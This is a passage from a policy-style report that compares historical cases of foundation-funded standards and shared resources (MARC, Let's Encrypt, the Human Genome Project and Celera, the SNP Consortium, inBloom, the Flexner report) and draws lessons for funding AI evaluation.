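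Sixteen other libraries took part. *The MARC Pilot Project* (Avram, 1968) reports that they received records for some 16,000 titles between November 1966 and June 1967, and about 50,000 records in all by the end of June 1968. Each library had to get the tapes working on its own computers, for tasks such as printing a catalogue in book form. The report includes the participants' accounts, so librarians elsewhere could read about the trial from its users as well as its designers.

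The pilot led to a revised format, MARC II, which standardised how a computer finds its way around a catalogue record. Titles and authors' names vary in length, so the computer cannot simply look for the title at the fortieth character. A record therefore has three parts:

- A leader of 24 characters gives basic facts, such as the record's total length.
- A directory lists every field in the record, with its code, length and position.
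- The fields hold the description itself, such as the author (code 100), the title (245) and the subject (650).

For example, a directory entry of 245003500120 means that field 245, the title, is 35 characters long and starts 120 characters into the data. Codes inside the field separate the main title from other details, such as the names that appear with it on the title page. A library can add a new kind of field without disturbing the rest, because software can skip any field it does not recognise.

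The Library of Congress began selling MARC records by subscription in March 1969, a little over three years after the grant. Some users had started earlier. *Research Library Bibliographic Processing System* (Kelly, 1970) describes how a US Air Force research library hired the firm Inforonics in June 1968 to build a system fully compatible with MARC II. In 1971 a cooperative of Ohio colleges, now called OCLC, began letting its members share catalogue records online. Once one member had catalogued a book, the others could reuse the record, so every new member made the format more useful.

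The American National Standards Institute adopted the record structure as a national standard in 1971, and the International Organization for Standardization followed in 1973 with ISO 2709. Both standards define only the container, which includes the leader, the directory and the marker that ends each field. They do not define the field codes, such as 245 for a title. Britain, Canada and other countries used their own codes for years, so libraries had to convert records from abroad. The United States and Canada merged their versions as MARC 21 in the late 1990s, and Britain switched to it in 2004.

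It still made sense to agree on the container first, because countries could then exchange tapes without settling every dispute over how to describe a book. AI evaluators could similarly agree on how to record a test run (the model version, tools, number of attempts and full transcript) and still choose their own questions.

MARC also shows how long lock-in can last. Its directory suited tapes, which a computer reads from one end to the other, but is awkward for linked data on the web. The Library of Congress began work on a replacement in 2011, but libraries still exchange MARC records because they hold hundreds of millions of them and their software is built around the format.

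Congress funds most of the Library of Congress's budget, including the staff who maintain MARC. Other libraries pay for their own systems, and many also pay for membership of services such as OCLC. The foundation money covered a trial run by an organisation that already had a budget, customers and a legal duty to catalogue books.

### Web encryption

Before a browser sends a password to a website, it needs to know that it has reached the real site. It checks the site's certificate, a digital document in which a trusted organisation, called a certificate authority, confirms that a particular encryption key belongs to that web address. Until 2015, site owners usually had to buy a certificate. *Let's Encrypt*, by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, reports that the five largest authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a basic one. Installing it often took more than an hour. One company, StartCom,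 gave certificates away for non-commercial use but charged to cancel them, which caused trouble in 2014 when a widespread security flaw forced many sites to replace theirs.

Two groups were working on a free, automatic alternative, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights charity, and the other at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They joined forces in May 2013 and set up a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), to run a new authority called Let's Encrypt. It opened to the public in December 2015.

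Let's Encrypt's certificates were useful only if browsers trusted them. ISRG considered buying a certificate authority that browsers already trusted, at an estimated cost of $1 million to $8 million. Instead, it made an agreement with IdenTrust, a commercial authority that vouched for Let's Encrypt's certificates from the start. The major browsers and operating systems did not all trust Let's Encrypt directly until August 2018.

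### Company money and foundation money

Let's Encrypt's first money came from commitments that Akamai, Cisco, EFF and Mozilla made in late 2014. Akamai and Cisco are companies that sell internet services and equipment, and EFF is a charity. Mozilla belongs to a nonprofit foundation but earns most of its money from deals with search engines. Dark Reading's *Let's Encrypt Leaves Beta* lists Facebook, Google Chrome and the French hosting company OVH among the other major sponsors by the time Let's Encrypt left its test phase. ISRG was then a project of the Linux Foundation, which is a trade association despite its name.

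| Source of ISRG's income | 2018 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors, mostly companies | 83% | 47% | 40% |
| Grants | 14%, including major gifts | 40% | 24% |
| Other donations | 3% | 10% | 23% |
| Fees for another ISRG service, and interest | not listed | not listed | 13% |

The 2018 figures are from Aas and colleagues, and the others are from ISRG's annual reports (2024, 2025), which cover January to October of each year. ISRG spent about $3 million in 2018. If its income was similar, grants and major gifts came to around $420,000, which is the most that foundations could have given.

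The later figures cover all of ISRG's work, and Let's Encrypt accounted for about half the cost of that work in 2025. "Grants" also includes government money. ISRG announced $1.5 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund for a separate project on safer software. According to Let's Encrypt, the Ford Foundation gave ISRG $1 million, but only after hundreds of millions of websites were using Let's Encrypt certificates. In November 2026, Let's Encrypt (2026) announced a contract worth more than €1 million from the Sovereign Tech Agency, the German public body that runs the Sovereign Tech Fund, for certificates that future quantum computers could not forge.

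Companies also have a say in how ISRG is run. Its ten directors in 2025 included people from Cisco, OVHcloud, Mozilla, Amazon Web Services, EFF and the University of Michigan, as well as three independents, one of whom chaired the board. Amazon runs its own certificate authority, so the board that oversees Let's Encrypt includes someone from a competitor.

### How an open protocol makes a provider replaceable

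Let's Encrypt's designers also wrote ACME, the set of messages that a website's software and a certificate authority exchange. In the most common version, the process works like this:

1. The website's software registers a key with the authority.
2. It asks for a certificate for a particular web address.
3. The authority sends back a random code.
4. The software puts a file containing the code at an agreed place on the website.
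5. The authority fetches the file, which shows that whoever asked controls the site.
6. The software sends a final request, and the authority issues the certificate.

The process is automated at both ends, which keeps costs low enough for the certificates to be free. They last 90 days, and the software renews them before they expire.

ISRG chose to take ACME to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which published it as a standard, RFC 8555, in 2019. A team of outside researchers built a mathematical model of the protocol and found weaknesses that the final version fixed. In early 2018 a security researcher, Franz Rosén, showed that one method of proving control of a site let customers of some hosting companies obtain certificates for other people's sites. Let's Encrypt immediately disabled that method and later replaced it.

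Because ACME is public, a website can change certificate authorities by pointing its software at a different address. Google and ZeroSSL, among others, now issue free certificates through ACME. Authorities that charge can use it too, since the standard lets them link each request to a customer's account. Websites can also switch software. Certbot, the most popular program among individual server owners, comes from EFF rather than ISRG, and dozens of other programs do the same job.

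An open protocol lets users leave easily, but starting a new authority is still hard because it has to win the trust of every major browser. That difficulty may be one reason so many sites have stayed. *Let's Encrypt Commits to Merkle Tree Certificates for Post-Quantum HTTPS* (2026) puts Let's Encrypt's share of all public certificates issued in early 2026 at 54.4%. The figure somewhat overstates its dominance, because short-lived certificates are replaced more often.

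With such concentration, one mistake can affect many websites. In January 2022 ISRG had to cancel about two million certificates because of an error in its checks. In response, its engineers wrote an addition to ACME that lets an authority tell websites to renew early, and the Internet Engineering Task Force has also published that addition.

The work also never ends. Portnoy and Warren (2026) wrote in *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* on 4 December that newly reported problems with encryption algorithms would require an urgent industry-wide effort, and that EFF was preparing Certbot to protect nearly 50 million domains. ISRG has no permanent income to pay for its share of such work, and although it served 762 million websites in 2025, it still had to ask for donations.

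### How the three cases compare

| | National income | MARC | Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a commercial rival? | No company published regular national estimates | Companies sold printed cards, but had no rival national format | Yes, several large companies sold certificates |
| Who governed it? | A board of rival interests, then the Commerce Department | The Library of Congress, then standards bodies for the structure | ISRG's board, with the Internet Engineering Task Force for the protocol |
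| Who adopted it first? | Social scientists and Hoover's Commerce Department | Sixteen libraries in the pilot | Small websites and the companies that host them |
| How long until it had permanent funding? | 14 years | About three years | It still has none |
| Who pays now? | Taxpayers | Taxpayers and libraries | Companies, governments, foundations and individuals |

All three spread through organisations that could bring in many users at once. The Commerce Department published its estimates for the whole country, and the Library of Congress already supplied records to other libraries. Around 200 hosting companies built Let's Encrypt into their services, so millions of site owners got certificates without asking for them. In AI, a government that buys a lot of software, or a cloud company that hosts other firms' models, could spread a test the same way.

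AI evaluation looks most like the third case, because companies already sell it. Let's Encrypt offered a basic certificate free and did not need to outspend the existing authorities. Its sponsors included companies that benefited from a safer web and did not depend on selling certificates. The closest equivalents to those sponsors in AI may be hospitals, banks and other large buyers, which want to know whether a system works and have no model to promote. They could jointly fund tests of accuracy and reliability, but they would have less reason to fund a test of whether an AI agent treats their own customers unfairly, so a donor would still have to pay for that.

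None of the three had to race a company to do the same job, as the public project to sequence the human genome did. All three also succeeded, so they can't show how often foundation funding fails. The school-data project inBloom, which also had foundation backing, closed within about a year of its launch.

### Where the foundations' part is overstated

The government already had much of the expertise that Philanthropy Roundtable says the "philanthropic impulse" of the time created to keep the government honest about the economy. Gay and Mitchell had both run wartime statistics for federal agencies, and they needed foundation money only because Wilson would not keep their bureau going. King had published an estimate of national income in 1915, before the NBER existed. Businessmen also helped to fund the NBER, and its research had to be useful to them. The Senate asked for official figures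 because of the Depression, not as part of any grant-maker's plan.

The foundations' main contribution was keeping the work going between the two crises. When the Senate made its request in 1932, the NBER had spent 12 years improving its methods and had an economist ready to lend. Without the grants, the Commerce Department would probably still have produced an estimate, but it would have taken longer or been worse.

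The Ford Foundation supported MARC indirectly. It funded the council, the council chose the project, and government employees designed the format. The Library of Congress was already looking into automation and would very likely have produced some machine-readable record with its own money. The grant sped up the work and involved 16 outside libraries before the format became fixed. A library working alone might have designed a format that suited only its own catalogue.

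Let's Encrypt is the weakest example of foundation funding. ISRG's *Annual Reports* describes the organisation as "100% funded by charitable contributions", but those contributions include sponsorship from technology companies as well as gifts from foundations and individuals. The project's early success is better evidence of what companies will pay for when they share a problem.

Its effect on encryption is also hard to separate from other causes. ISRG reports that the encrypted share of page loads rose from 39% to over 95% in many parts of the world within ten years, but does not claim all the credit. During the same period, browsers began to mark unencrypted sites as insecure, which gave owners another reason to switch. Aas and colleagues found that most sites using Let's Encrypt were new to encryption. But among popular, long-established sites that used it in 2019, 75% had previously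 used a certificate from another authority. For those sites, Let's Encrypt mainly saved money and trouble. The established authorities did not cut their list prices in response. In 2019 the same five basic certificates cost an average of $185, slightly more than before the free ones arrived.

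## How did charitable funding affect access to the human genome?

Governments and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, were already giving away human genetic data when a company set out to sell it. Let's Encrypt, by contrast, gave away something that companies already sold. The genome case is the closest test of whether it helps to fund a shared resource before a company sets the terms.

The human genome is a set of DNA chains with about 3 billion units, called bases, of four kinds, written A, C, G and T. Sequencing means working out their order. Stretches of DNA called genes carry instructions for making proteins, so a gene's sequence can help researchers trace an inherited disease and design a test for it. A machine in the late 1990s read only a few hundred bases at a time, a scientist who joined the work in 1997 recalls in an account by Wellcome. Laboratories therefore broke the DNA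 into fragments, read each one, and used computers to join the pieces where they overlapped. The Human Genome Project, a public effort that began in 1990, expected sequencing the genome to take 15 years and cost about $200 million a year.

### The Bermuda Principles

Wellcome joined the Human Genome Project partly to keep the work out of private hands. In the early 1990s an American entrepreneur, Frederick Bourke, offered to pay John Sulston and Robert Waterston to sequence the human genome privately. The two were then sequencing the DNA of a nematode worm. James Watson, who ran the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), warned Britain's Medical Research Council that it might lose Sulston, and Wellcome agreed to help fund a British programme. Morgan (2011), in *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, recalls looking at sites with Sulston, who thought the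 chicken sheds at a poultry research centre would do. Wellcome instead bought an old engineering laboratory near Cambridge, which opened in 1993 as the Sanger Centre, with Sulston as director.

In February 1996 Wellcome hosted a meeting in Bermuda for about 50 scientists and officials from the countries taking part. Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace what happened there to the worm researchers, who had long shared data before publishing it. Sulston and Waterston proposed the same practice for human DNA, and Sulston wrote a draft on a whiteboard. It asked large centres to do two things:

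- put every assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases online automatically, preferably each day
- send finished sequence to the public databases immediately.

The previous American rule had allowed six months to release data. Daily release would let centres see each other's work and avoid sequencing the same region, and would stop the biggest centres from exploiting a private head start. It would also make patents harder to get, because a patent has to cover something new. The people at the meeting objected to patents on raw sequence whose function nobody knew, but not to all gene patents. Some hoped that free data would lead other people to patentable inventions.

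Some geneticists thought the rule was bad science. Maynard Olson, who had mapped the yeast genome, boycotted the meeting and said later that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check whether its machine was working properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of the nonprofit Institute for Genomic Research, argued in *Science* against imposing the rule on every laboratory. HUGO's *Summary of Principles Agreed at the First International Strategy Meeting* (1996), the official record, states that all participants endorsed the principles, but Olson doubts that even a majority did.

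Funding influenced the release of data more than the vote did. Wellcome and the NIH, which together paid for 90% of the project's human sequencing, soon made rapid release a condition of their grants. Germany's research ministry had promised a group of drug and chemical companies three months of privileged access to its scientists' data. In March 1997 two American officials warned the ministry that a country with such a policy was not really taking part in the project, and by early 1998 the ministry had exempted its sequencing laboratories from the agreement. China joined in 1999 on condition that its funders accepted daily release.

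In 1997 some centres were still releasing data only once a quarter, not daily as the rule required. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was often an aspiration. It was still a useful one, since even quarterly release was twice as fast as the old rule required.

### Celera

In May 1998 Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, later named Celera Genomics, that would sequence the whole genome within three years. It planned to invest $200 million, sell the data and patent some of the genes, according to BioWorld. The public project first mapped the genome and then sequenced it region by region. Celera would skip the mapping, break up the whole genome at once and reassemble it by computer. Venter promised to publish data every three months, but nothing bound the company to do so.

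Wellcome responded within days by increasing its funding. The Sanger Centre's *Wellcome Trust Announces Major Increase in Human Genome Sequencing* (1998) reports that the charity doubled its share of the work from a sixth of the genome to a third. It committed another £110 million over seven years, for a total of £205 million. The increase was worth roughly $180 million at the 1998 exchange rate, nearly as much as the company planned to spend. Wellcome also said it was prepared to challenge patents based solely on DNA sequence, and offered to discuss having up to half the genome sequenced in Britain.

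Not all of the increase was a response to Celera. Wellcome was already considering the Sanger Centre's request for money to speed up sequencing when the news broke, according to yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* Wellcome might have paid for some of the extra work anyway, though perhaps later.

Some people in Washington asked why taxpayers should keep funding a job that a company had offered to do. At a congressional hearing that June, Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson at the NIH, argued that only the public project was committed to filling every gap, and that Celera's shareholders might later decide to stop giving data away. Congress let the funding continue. The project moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and added a rough draft for much earlier release. To pay for the faster schedule, Wellcome released £48 million over 12 months and the American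 government gave three centres about £50 million (Sanger Centre, *UK & America accelerate Human Genome Project for year 2000*, 1999).

The race ended in a negotiated tie in June 2000, when Venter and Collins joined President Bill Clinton at the White House to announce that both sides had a draft. The two sides published in rival journals the following February. Celera had used the public project's free data in its own assembly. Celera never began the quarterly releases and stopped sequencing in 2001. The public project continued until April 2003. Morgan notes that Celera eventually deposited its sequence in the main American public database.

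### Why drug companies paid for free data

Some companies wanted genetic data to be free. People's DNA differs at many single bases, called single-nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs. A map of SNPs helps researchers find the genes that affect a disease or a patient's response to a drug. In April 1999 ten large drug companies, including Pfizer, Novartis and Bayer, joined Wellcome in a nonprofit to make such a map and give it away. Each company promised $3 million and Wellcome $14 million, for a total of $44 million.

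The SNP Consortium (1999) told the NIH that it had considered three alternatives: waiting for academic researchers, helping them work faster, and leaving the job to specialist firms that would license the result. It judged the existing projects inadequate in quality and timing, and its members wanted one map that the whole industry could use. Each member could have built a private map, but Russo, in *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms*, puts the cost of doing so at tens of millions of dollars. According to Progress Educational Trust's *consortium to map snps for clinical application*, they also feared that smaller firms would patent the same material and restrict research. They expected to make their money from drugs, so a free map cost them little future income and saved them from buying one.

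Russo credits Wellcome's $14 million with helping to persuade the companies to join. Without it, each company would have had to pay $4.4 million, still far less than the cost of a private map, so the subsidy was probably not decisive. Wellcome's presence as a large member with no drugs to sell may have mattered as much, because it helped ten rivals believe that none of them would get special treatment.

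The consortium's contracts required the academic centres doing the work to meet quarterly production targets, and the consortium could move work away from a centre that missed them. Companies could leave only if the project underperformed. Nobody, including the members and the laboratories, would get early access to unpublished SNPs.

However, the consortium held back each SNP until it had mapped the SNP to its place on the genome, because publishing sooner might have helped outsiders to patent it. Meanwhile, it filed its own patent applications, only to prove the date of each discovery. It planned to publish the mapped SNPs every quarter in the first year and every month in the second. Morgan counts this policy as an extension of the Bermuda Principles, but it was looser and put equal access ahead of speed.

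The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs in two years and map half of them. It eventually identified and mapped more than 1.4 million, according to BioWorld.

### Research on the genes that Celera held

The best evidence on how Celera's terms affected research comes from *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2010). Of 27,882 known genes, Williams identified 1,682 that were in Celera's 2001 draft but not yet in the public data. For up to two years, anyone who wanted those sequences had to get them from Celera. Academics could use them freely for non-commercial work but could not pass them on, and commercial users had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access to the database, even though they knew the public project would release all the genes by 2003.

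Williams first compared these genes with 2,851 others that had entered the public domain in 2001.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least tentative evidence linking the gene to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Strong evidence of such a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect, because public laboratories had sequenced genes of known medical value first and left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams adjusted for how many papers each gene had attracted before 2001, the difference in later papers fell from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, and the difference in diagnostic tests fell from 2.3 percentage points to 1.4.

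She then followed the same genes over time, so that differences in importance between genes could not distort the comparison. Researchers published about 0.11 fewer papers per year on a gene while Celera held it, compared with an average of 0.24 for all genes.

Her third test used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and a gene's earlier popularity with researchers did not predict its release year. The rate of new papers on the later group soon caught up with the rate for the earlier group, but several years afterwards the later genes were still less likely to have a known link to a trait. The results are consistent with each extra year under Celera's terms setting research on a gene back by a year, which nobody later made up.

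Williams estimates that Celera's terms reduced research and products by 20% to 30% overall. That is a large effect given that academics could use the data for free, and she suggests several reasons for it. One scientist told Williams that she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. To get a licence, a company with an idea for a test had to describe it to Celera, which was also developing tests.

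The study has two important limits. Researchers who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on others instead, in which case total research fell by less than 20% to 30%. Williams also takes Celera's entry as given. If competition from Celera led the public project to finish two years early, research on every gene could start sooner, and that gain might outweigh the loss on 6% of them. Maxson Jones and colleagues cite her results as showing that daily release was better for innovation than Celera's approach. That is a fair judgement of the terms of access, but her results do not show that the world would have been better off without Celera.

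### Why patents had less effect

Public argument at the time was mostly about patents. When Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, endorsed the rapid release of raw genome data in March 2000, investors thought the two leaders were condemning all gene patents, and American biotechnology shares had one of their worst days up to then. Yet Venter ended up with only 15 patents from human sequencing, most from before his time at Celera, and the public project's laboratories also patented genetic discoveries.

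Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, used two methods, and both suggested that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on later research or commercial investment. The first method compared genes in successful American patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. The second used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, which makes an application's success partly a matter of luck.

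Heidi Williams worked on both studies, so the contrast with her Celera result does not reflect a dispute between rival researchers. Patented genes had looked more valuable than others before they were patented, while Celera's had looked less valuable. She accounted for these initial differences in both studies, so the contrast does not come from ignoring gene quality.

More likely, the two kinds of control worked differently. A patent discloses what it covers, so a scientist can read the sequence and start work without asking permission. Celera's contract controlled the data itself, so a scientist had to accept its conditions before seeing any of it. Enforcement may also matter. An American patent on gene fragments caused little trouble in 1998, apparently because its owner did not enforce it against researchers. We cannot tell from the two results which difference mattered more. Together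 they suggest that a donor who wants a resource to be widely used should worry more about what people must agree to before they can see it than about who owns it.

### What would have happened without Wellcome?

The public would almost certainly have got access to the genome even without Wellcome's money. The American government had started the project and was paying for most of it. In the 1999 sprint it put in slightly more than Wellcome, on top of years of earlier spending. A sequence is the same whoever produces it, so Celera's customers could switch to the public version as soon as it appeared. The risk was therefore that public access would be delayed, rather than the lock-in that Arthur modelled.

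Wellcome's money probably shortened that delay. If genes were spread evenly, the third of the genome it paid for held about 9,300 of the genes in Williams's data, more than five times the number that Celera had to itself. Without Wellcome, Celera would not have controlled all of these, because American centres would have taken over some of the work, other researchers had already sequenced many important genes, and Celera's own draft would have been worse with less public data. But the share of genes under Celera's terms would probably have been well above 6%, and perhaps for longer than two years.

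Wellcome also kept the project public when others might have given way. In 1992 its offer gave Sulston an alternative to Bourke's company, and he later wrote the first draft of the Bermuda Principles. In 1998 officials at the US Department of Energy, one of the project's founders, considered a joint venture with Celera, but the plan collapsed when Wellcome's leaders found out. Wellcome made its pledge a month before Congress debated whether to continue, so American politicians knew that a public version would go ahead in Britain whatever they decided. This suggests that a second large funder, which did not depend on Congress, made the first harder to displace, though it does not prove that the American effort would have failed alone.

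Early charitable funding established the rule of open release, but Celera also deserves some credit because commercial competition then sped up the work. The public project set its faster timetable only after the company appeared, and Wellcome's largest funding increase came that same week.

### What AI evaluation shares with the genome project

Anyone could check whether a centre was following the Bermuda rule by looking for new data on its website. AI evaluation could have equally plain rules, such as the proposal by Singh and colleagues that leaderboards publish every score, including those of private versions. It also helped that worm researchers had tried early release for years before anyone asked the human project to adopt it. That is a reason to test a reporting rule among a few evaluators before pressing it on the whole field.

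Grant conditions are harder to copy in AI evaluation. Wellcome and the NIH could enforce their rule because laboratories needed their money and wanted to belong to the project. Donors can impose similar conditions on the evaluators they support, but AI developers do not need their grants. Wellcome's £205 million was also several times the $57 million that donors clearly committed to AI evaluation in 2024.

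The genome project's output was also unusually easy to measure, so a funder could tell how much of the work was done and how well. In 1997 the project defined finished sequence as having no more than one error in 10,000 bases, and centres agreed to exchange raw data and reassemble one another's work to look for mistakes. With AI evaluations, nobody can say what fraction of a system's dangerous abilities a set of tests has covered, and two competent teams may disagree about the result.

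Public laboratories also had the advantage of needing nothing from Celera, because both sides had access to human DNA and the public project could produce a full substitute for the company's data. An AI evaluator, by contrast, cannot make its own copy of a developer's unreleased model. A finished genome also stays useful for decades, whereas a benchmark becomes less useful over time, and publishing its questions and answers every night would make it useless within days.

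The SNP Consortium is the better model for tests that have to stay secret for a while. It withheld data for a stated reason, released the data once that reason no longer applied, and gave its paying members no early access. If FrontierMath had followed the same rule, OpenAI could still have paid for the problems but would not have seen them before its competitors. A pooled fund for AI evaluation could write that rule into its first contract, and companies might accept it, as the drug companies did, because their rivals would not get early access either.

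## When has foundation-backed standard-setting failed or done harm?

Wellcome and the NIH imposed their data rule on laboratories that had applied for their money. Foundations have run into more trouble when a standard also affects people who never applied. inBloom, a project to standardise American school records, closed in 2014 after parents turned against it. The Flexner report of 1910, which set out what a medical school should be, gave its backers most of what they wanted and may have saved lives. But five of the seven medical schools that trained Black doctors closed in the years around its publication.

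### What inBloom built

American schools kept pupils' records in paper files and in many programs that could not exchange data. inBloom's founders wanted to put the records in one online store, in a common format, so that a teacher could see a child's scores and history together. The code was open source, and any company's learning software could connect to the store if a school district allowed it.

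Part of inBloom's aim was to weaken companies that already dominated the market. *The Legacy of inBloom* (Bulger, McCormick and Pitcan, 2017) traces its design to Wireless Generation, an education technology firm. Two of the firm's executives had complained in 2008 that three publishers controlled almost 85% of the school textbook market. In 2011 the Gates Foundation gave $83.3 million for a single year's work, and with the Carnegie Corporation's help the total reached about $100 million.

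The people consulted were mostly officials and technologists. Wireless Generation developed the idea with Gates Foundation staff, and the national association of state school chiefs backed it. Nine states with more than 11 million pupils signed up. The federal government gave them a financial reason to do so by offering states $4.35 billion in grants, partly for data systems. New York required its districts to take part in inBloom to be eligible for that money.

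Bulger and colleagues found that only the Colorado and Illinois schools seemed to have involved teachers directly. Some districts wanted to run their own copies of the system. James Peterson, technology chief of the schools in Bloomington, Illinois, recalls inBloom's staff answering that there would not be 50 copies around the country, and he thought there would probably not be even one.

### Why parents and states withdrew

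inBloom launched publicly in February 2013. That April, an invitation to a parents' meeting in New York listed what the store would hold, including children's names, addresses, photographs, grades, and disciplinary, health and special education records. About 150 people came, but nobody from inBloom or the Gates Foundation did.

Parents feared that companies would obtain the data and that an old disciplinary record could damage a child's prospects. The timing made these fears worse. News Corp had bought most of Wireless Generation in 2010, shortly before the phone-hacking scandal at its British newspapers. Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in summer 2013, and later that year hackers stole the details of about 70 million customers of the retailer Target.

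inBloom replied that no outside company would see the data unless a district or state authorised it. Several people who worked with the system thought it more secure than what most districts had. But the reply also confirmed that officials, and not parents, would decide who saw a child's records. Jeff Alderson, the technical architect of New York's version, said that inBloom's representatives kept answering "an emotionally charged question with a non-emotional technical answer". They also had trouble explaining what a child would gain. The New York education department's communications director repeatedly asked for examples he could give to teachers and parents.

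Louisiana left inBloom in April 2013, after conflicting reports about whether its districts were sending it pupils' social security numbers. Georgia, Kentucky and Delaware distanced themselves in May, and North Carolina's only pilot district pulled out in August. Jefferson County, Colorado, had worked harder than most to explain the project, but in November its voters elected a school board majority that opposed it. By then only three of the nine states remained.

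New York was the last large participant in inBloom. About 40 of its districts asked to leave, even though they might lose federal money. A court dismissed a lawsuit by parents in February 2014, but in March the legislature banned the state from giving identifiable student data to any service of this kind. inBloom announced its closure in April.

### What the Data & Society study concluded

In a study for the research institute Data & Society, Bulger and colleagues concluded that inBloom failed because the public had little tolerance for uncertainty and the project never won the support of the people it was meant to serve. They also thought it had started too big. Its former chief executive, Iwan Streichenberger, would have preferred to start with a small product and expand. Sharren Bates, who managed the product, disagreed, arguing that software companies would not connect to a service until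 they had seen it work at full scale.

After inBloom closed, schools bought separate, closed systems from private companies. Campus Technology's *Autopsy for the Failure That Was inBloom* (2017) reports that state legislatures considered more than 400 bills on pupils' data, but that Bulger still believed most popular products would fail the tests people had applied to inBloom. Because inBloom had published its plans and policies, critics could examine it more easily, and it attracted more attention than companies that developed their products in private. A donor whose open standard fails may therefore leave the field more commercial and less transparent than before.

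The study is candid and detailed, but it relies heavily on people who built or bought the system. Only one of the 18 interviewees, Leonie Haimson of the advocacy group Class Size Matters, had led the opposition. Data & Society discloses that it has received money from Microsoft and the Gates Foundation, and that one of the three researchers had worked for a contractor on New York's related data portal. It says no funder played a role in the analysis.

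This may partly explain why the study treats the opposition largely as a communication problem. Bulger told Education Week (2017) that "not understanding something is not a reason for not allowing it to happen". Some parents did misunderstand inBloom, but a parent could understand it fully and still object to a state official deciding which companies could read her son's disciplinary record. A right to refuse might have satisfied her, but clearer leaflets would not have.

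### The Flexner report

In the nineteenth century, many American doctors trained at commercial schools that their lecturers owned. A typical course had two sixteen-week terms, the second repeating the first, and the main entrance requirement was the fee. The American Medical Association set up a council in 1904 to raise standards, and in 1908 the council asked the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching to survey the schools. According to *Medical specialty certification in the United States*, the council wanted the survey to promote reforms it had already chosen.

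The foundation paid for the work, as the introduction to Flexner's *Medical Education in the United States and Canada* (1910) records. Its author, Abraham Flexner, was a former headteacher with no medical training. He covered 155 schools in 18 months and, according to the encyclopedia entry *The Flexner Report*, examined five things at each:

- its entrance requirements
- the size and training of its teaching staff
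- its endowment and fees
- its laboratories
- its access to a hospital whose doctors would teach.

All five describe a school's resources and rules, and none measures how well its graduates treated patients. Meeting them was also expensive, and nearly half the schools had incomes below $10,000 a year. Defenders of the cheap schools said these schools gave poor students a chance. The report's introduction calls this argument insincere and answers that a poor boy had no right to enter a profession if he was unwilling to prepare for it properly, but many students could not afford the preparation.

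### How the criteria became compulsory

The Carnegie Foundation had no power to close a school, but state licensing boards could make a school's degree worthless. University of Houston's *The Flexner Report* explains that the boards' federation, founded in 1912, accepted the AMA's ratings of schools as authoritative. The AMA's members were doctors, and fewer graduates meant less competition for them.

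Rockefeller money then helped the schools that survived. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Flexner went on to direct medical grants at the General Education Board, a Rockefeller charity. The board began with Johns Hopkins University in 1913 and later gave large sums to Yale and Vanderbilt. John D. Rockefeller earmarked a further $45 million for the programme. Rockefeller officials required schools to work with a hospital and to employ teachers who gave up private practice. The officials knew that the programme's success might put the worst schools out of business. Nearly half the schools that Flexner investigated closed within 20 years.

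### The Black medical schools

Flexner recommended keeping only two of the seven Black medical schools, Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville. *HBCUs and the Production of Doctors* quotes his verdict that the others were "in no position to make any contribution of value" to Black Americans' health. The other five schools had closed by 1924. The Mississippi Free Press reports that 29% of the Black doctors practising in the South in 1906 had trained at schools that would soon close.

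Flexner supported training Black doctors partly to protect white people from infection. "The negro must be educated not only for his sake but for ours," he wrote, in a passage that Washington University School of Medicine's *Flexner Report on Medical Education published* reproduces. His defenders reply that he objected to bad training for anyone, and thought Black Americans needed good schools more than they needed many schools.

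*Projected Estimates of African American Medical Graduates of Closed Historically Black Medical Schools* (Campbell, Corral and colleagues, 2020) estimates how many doctors the five schools would have trained by 2019 if they had stayed open. It starts each school at its historical average, between 3 and 11 graduates a year, and increases the number steadily to a maximum of 100. It uses a faster growth rate based on Morehouse, a Black medical school that produced 20 graduates in 1985 and 73 in 2019, and a slower one based on Howard and Meharry.

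| Extra graduates each year, per school | All five schools stay open | Only the two that outlasted 1912 stay open |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (from Morehouse) | 35,315 | 13,403 |
| 0.9 (from Howard and Meharry together) | 27,773 | 10,587 |
| 0.45 (the same rate, shared between the two) | about 15,500 | about 6,200 |

The first two rows are Campbell and colleagues' figures. The third corrects what appears to be an error. Howard and Meharry together grew from about 100 graduates in 1930 to 181 in 2019, an increase of 0.9 a year for the two schools combined, but Campbell and colleagues applied the full 0.9 to each closed school. Halving that rate brings the lowest estimate well below the 10,000 they present as conservative.

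The totals also include graduates who were not Black. In 2019, 71% of new doctors from Howard, Meharry and Morehouse were Black. Using that share, Campbell and colleagues calculate that the five schools would have added 355 Black doctors that year, an increase of 29%. At the halved rate, the increase would be about 15%. All these figures assume that small, poor schools would have survived the Depression and later decades, which nobody can know. They are best read as evidence that the loss probably ran to thousands of doctors and could have been much larger.

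### Gains, and the dispute over cause

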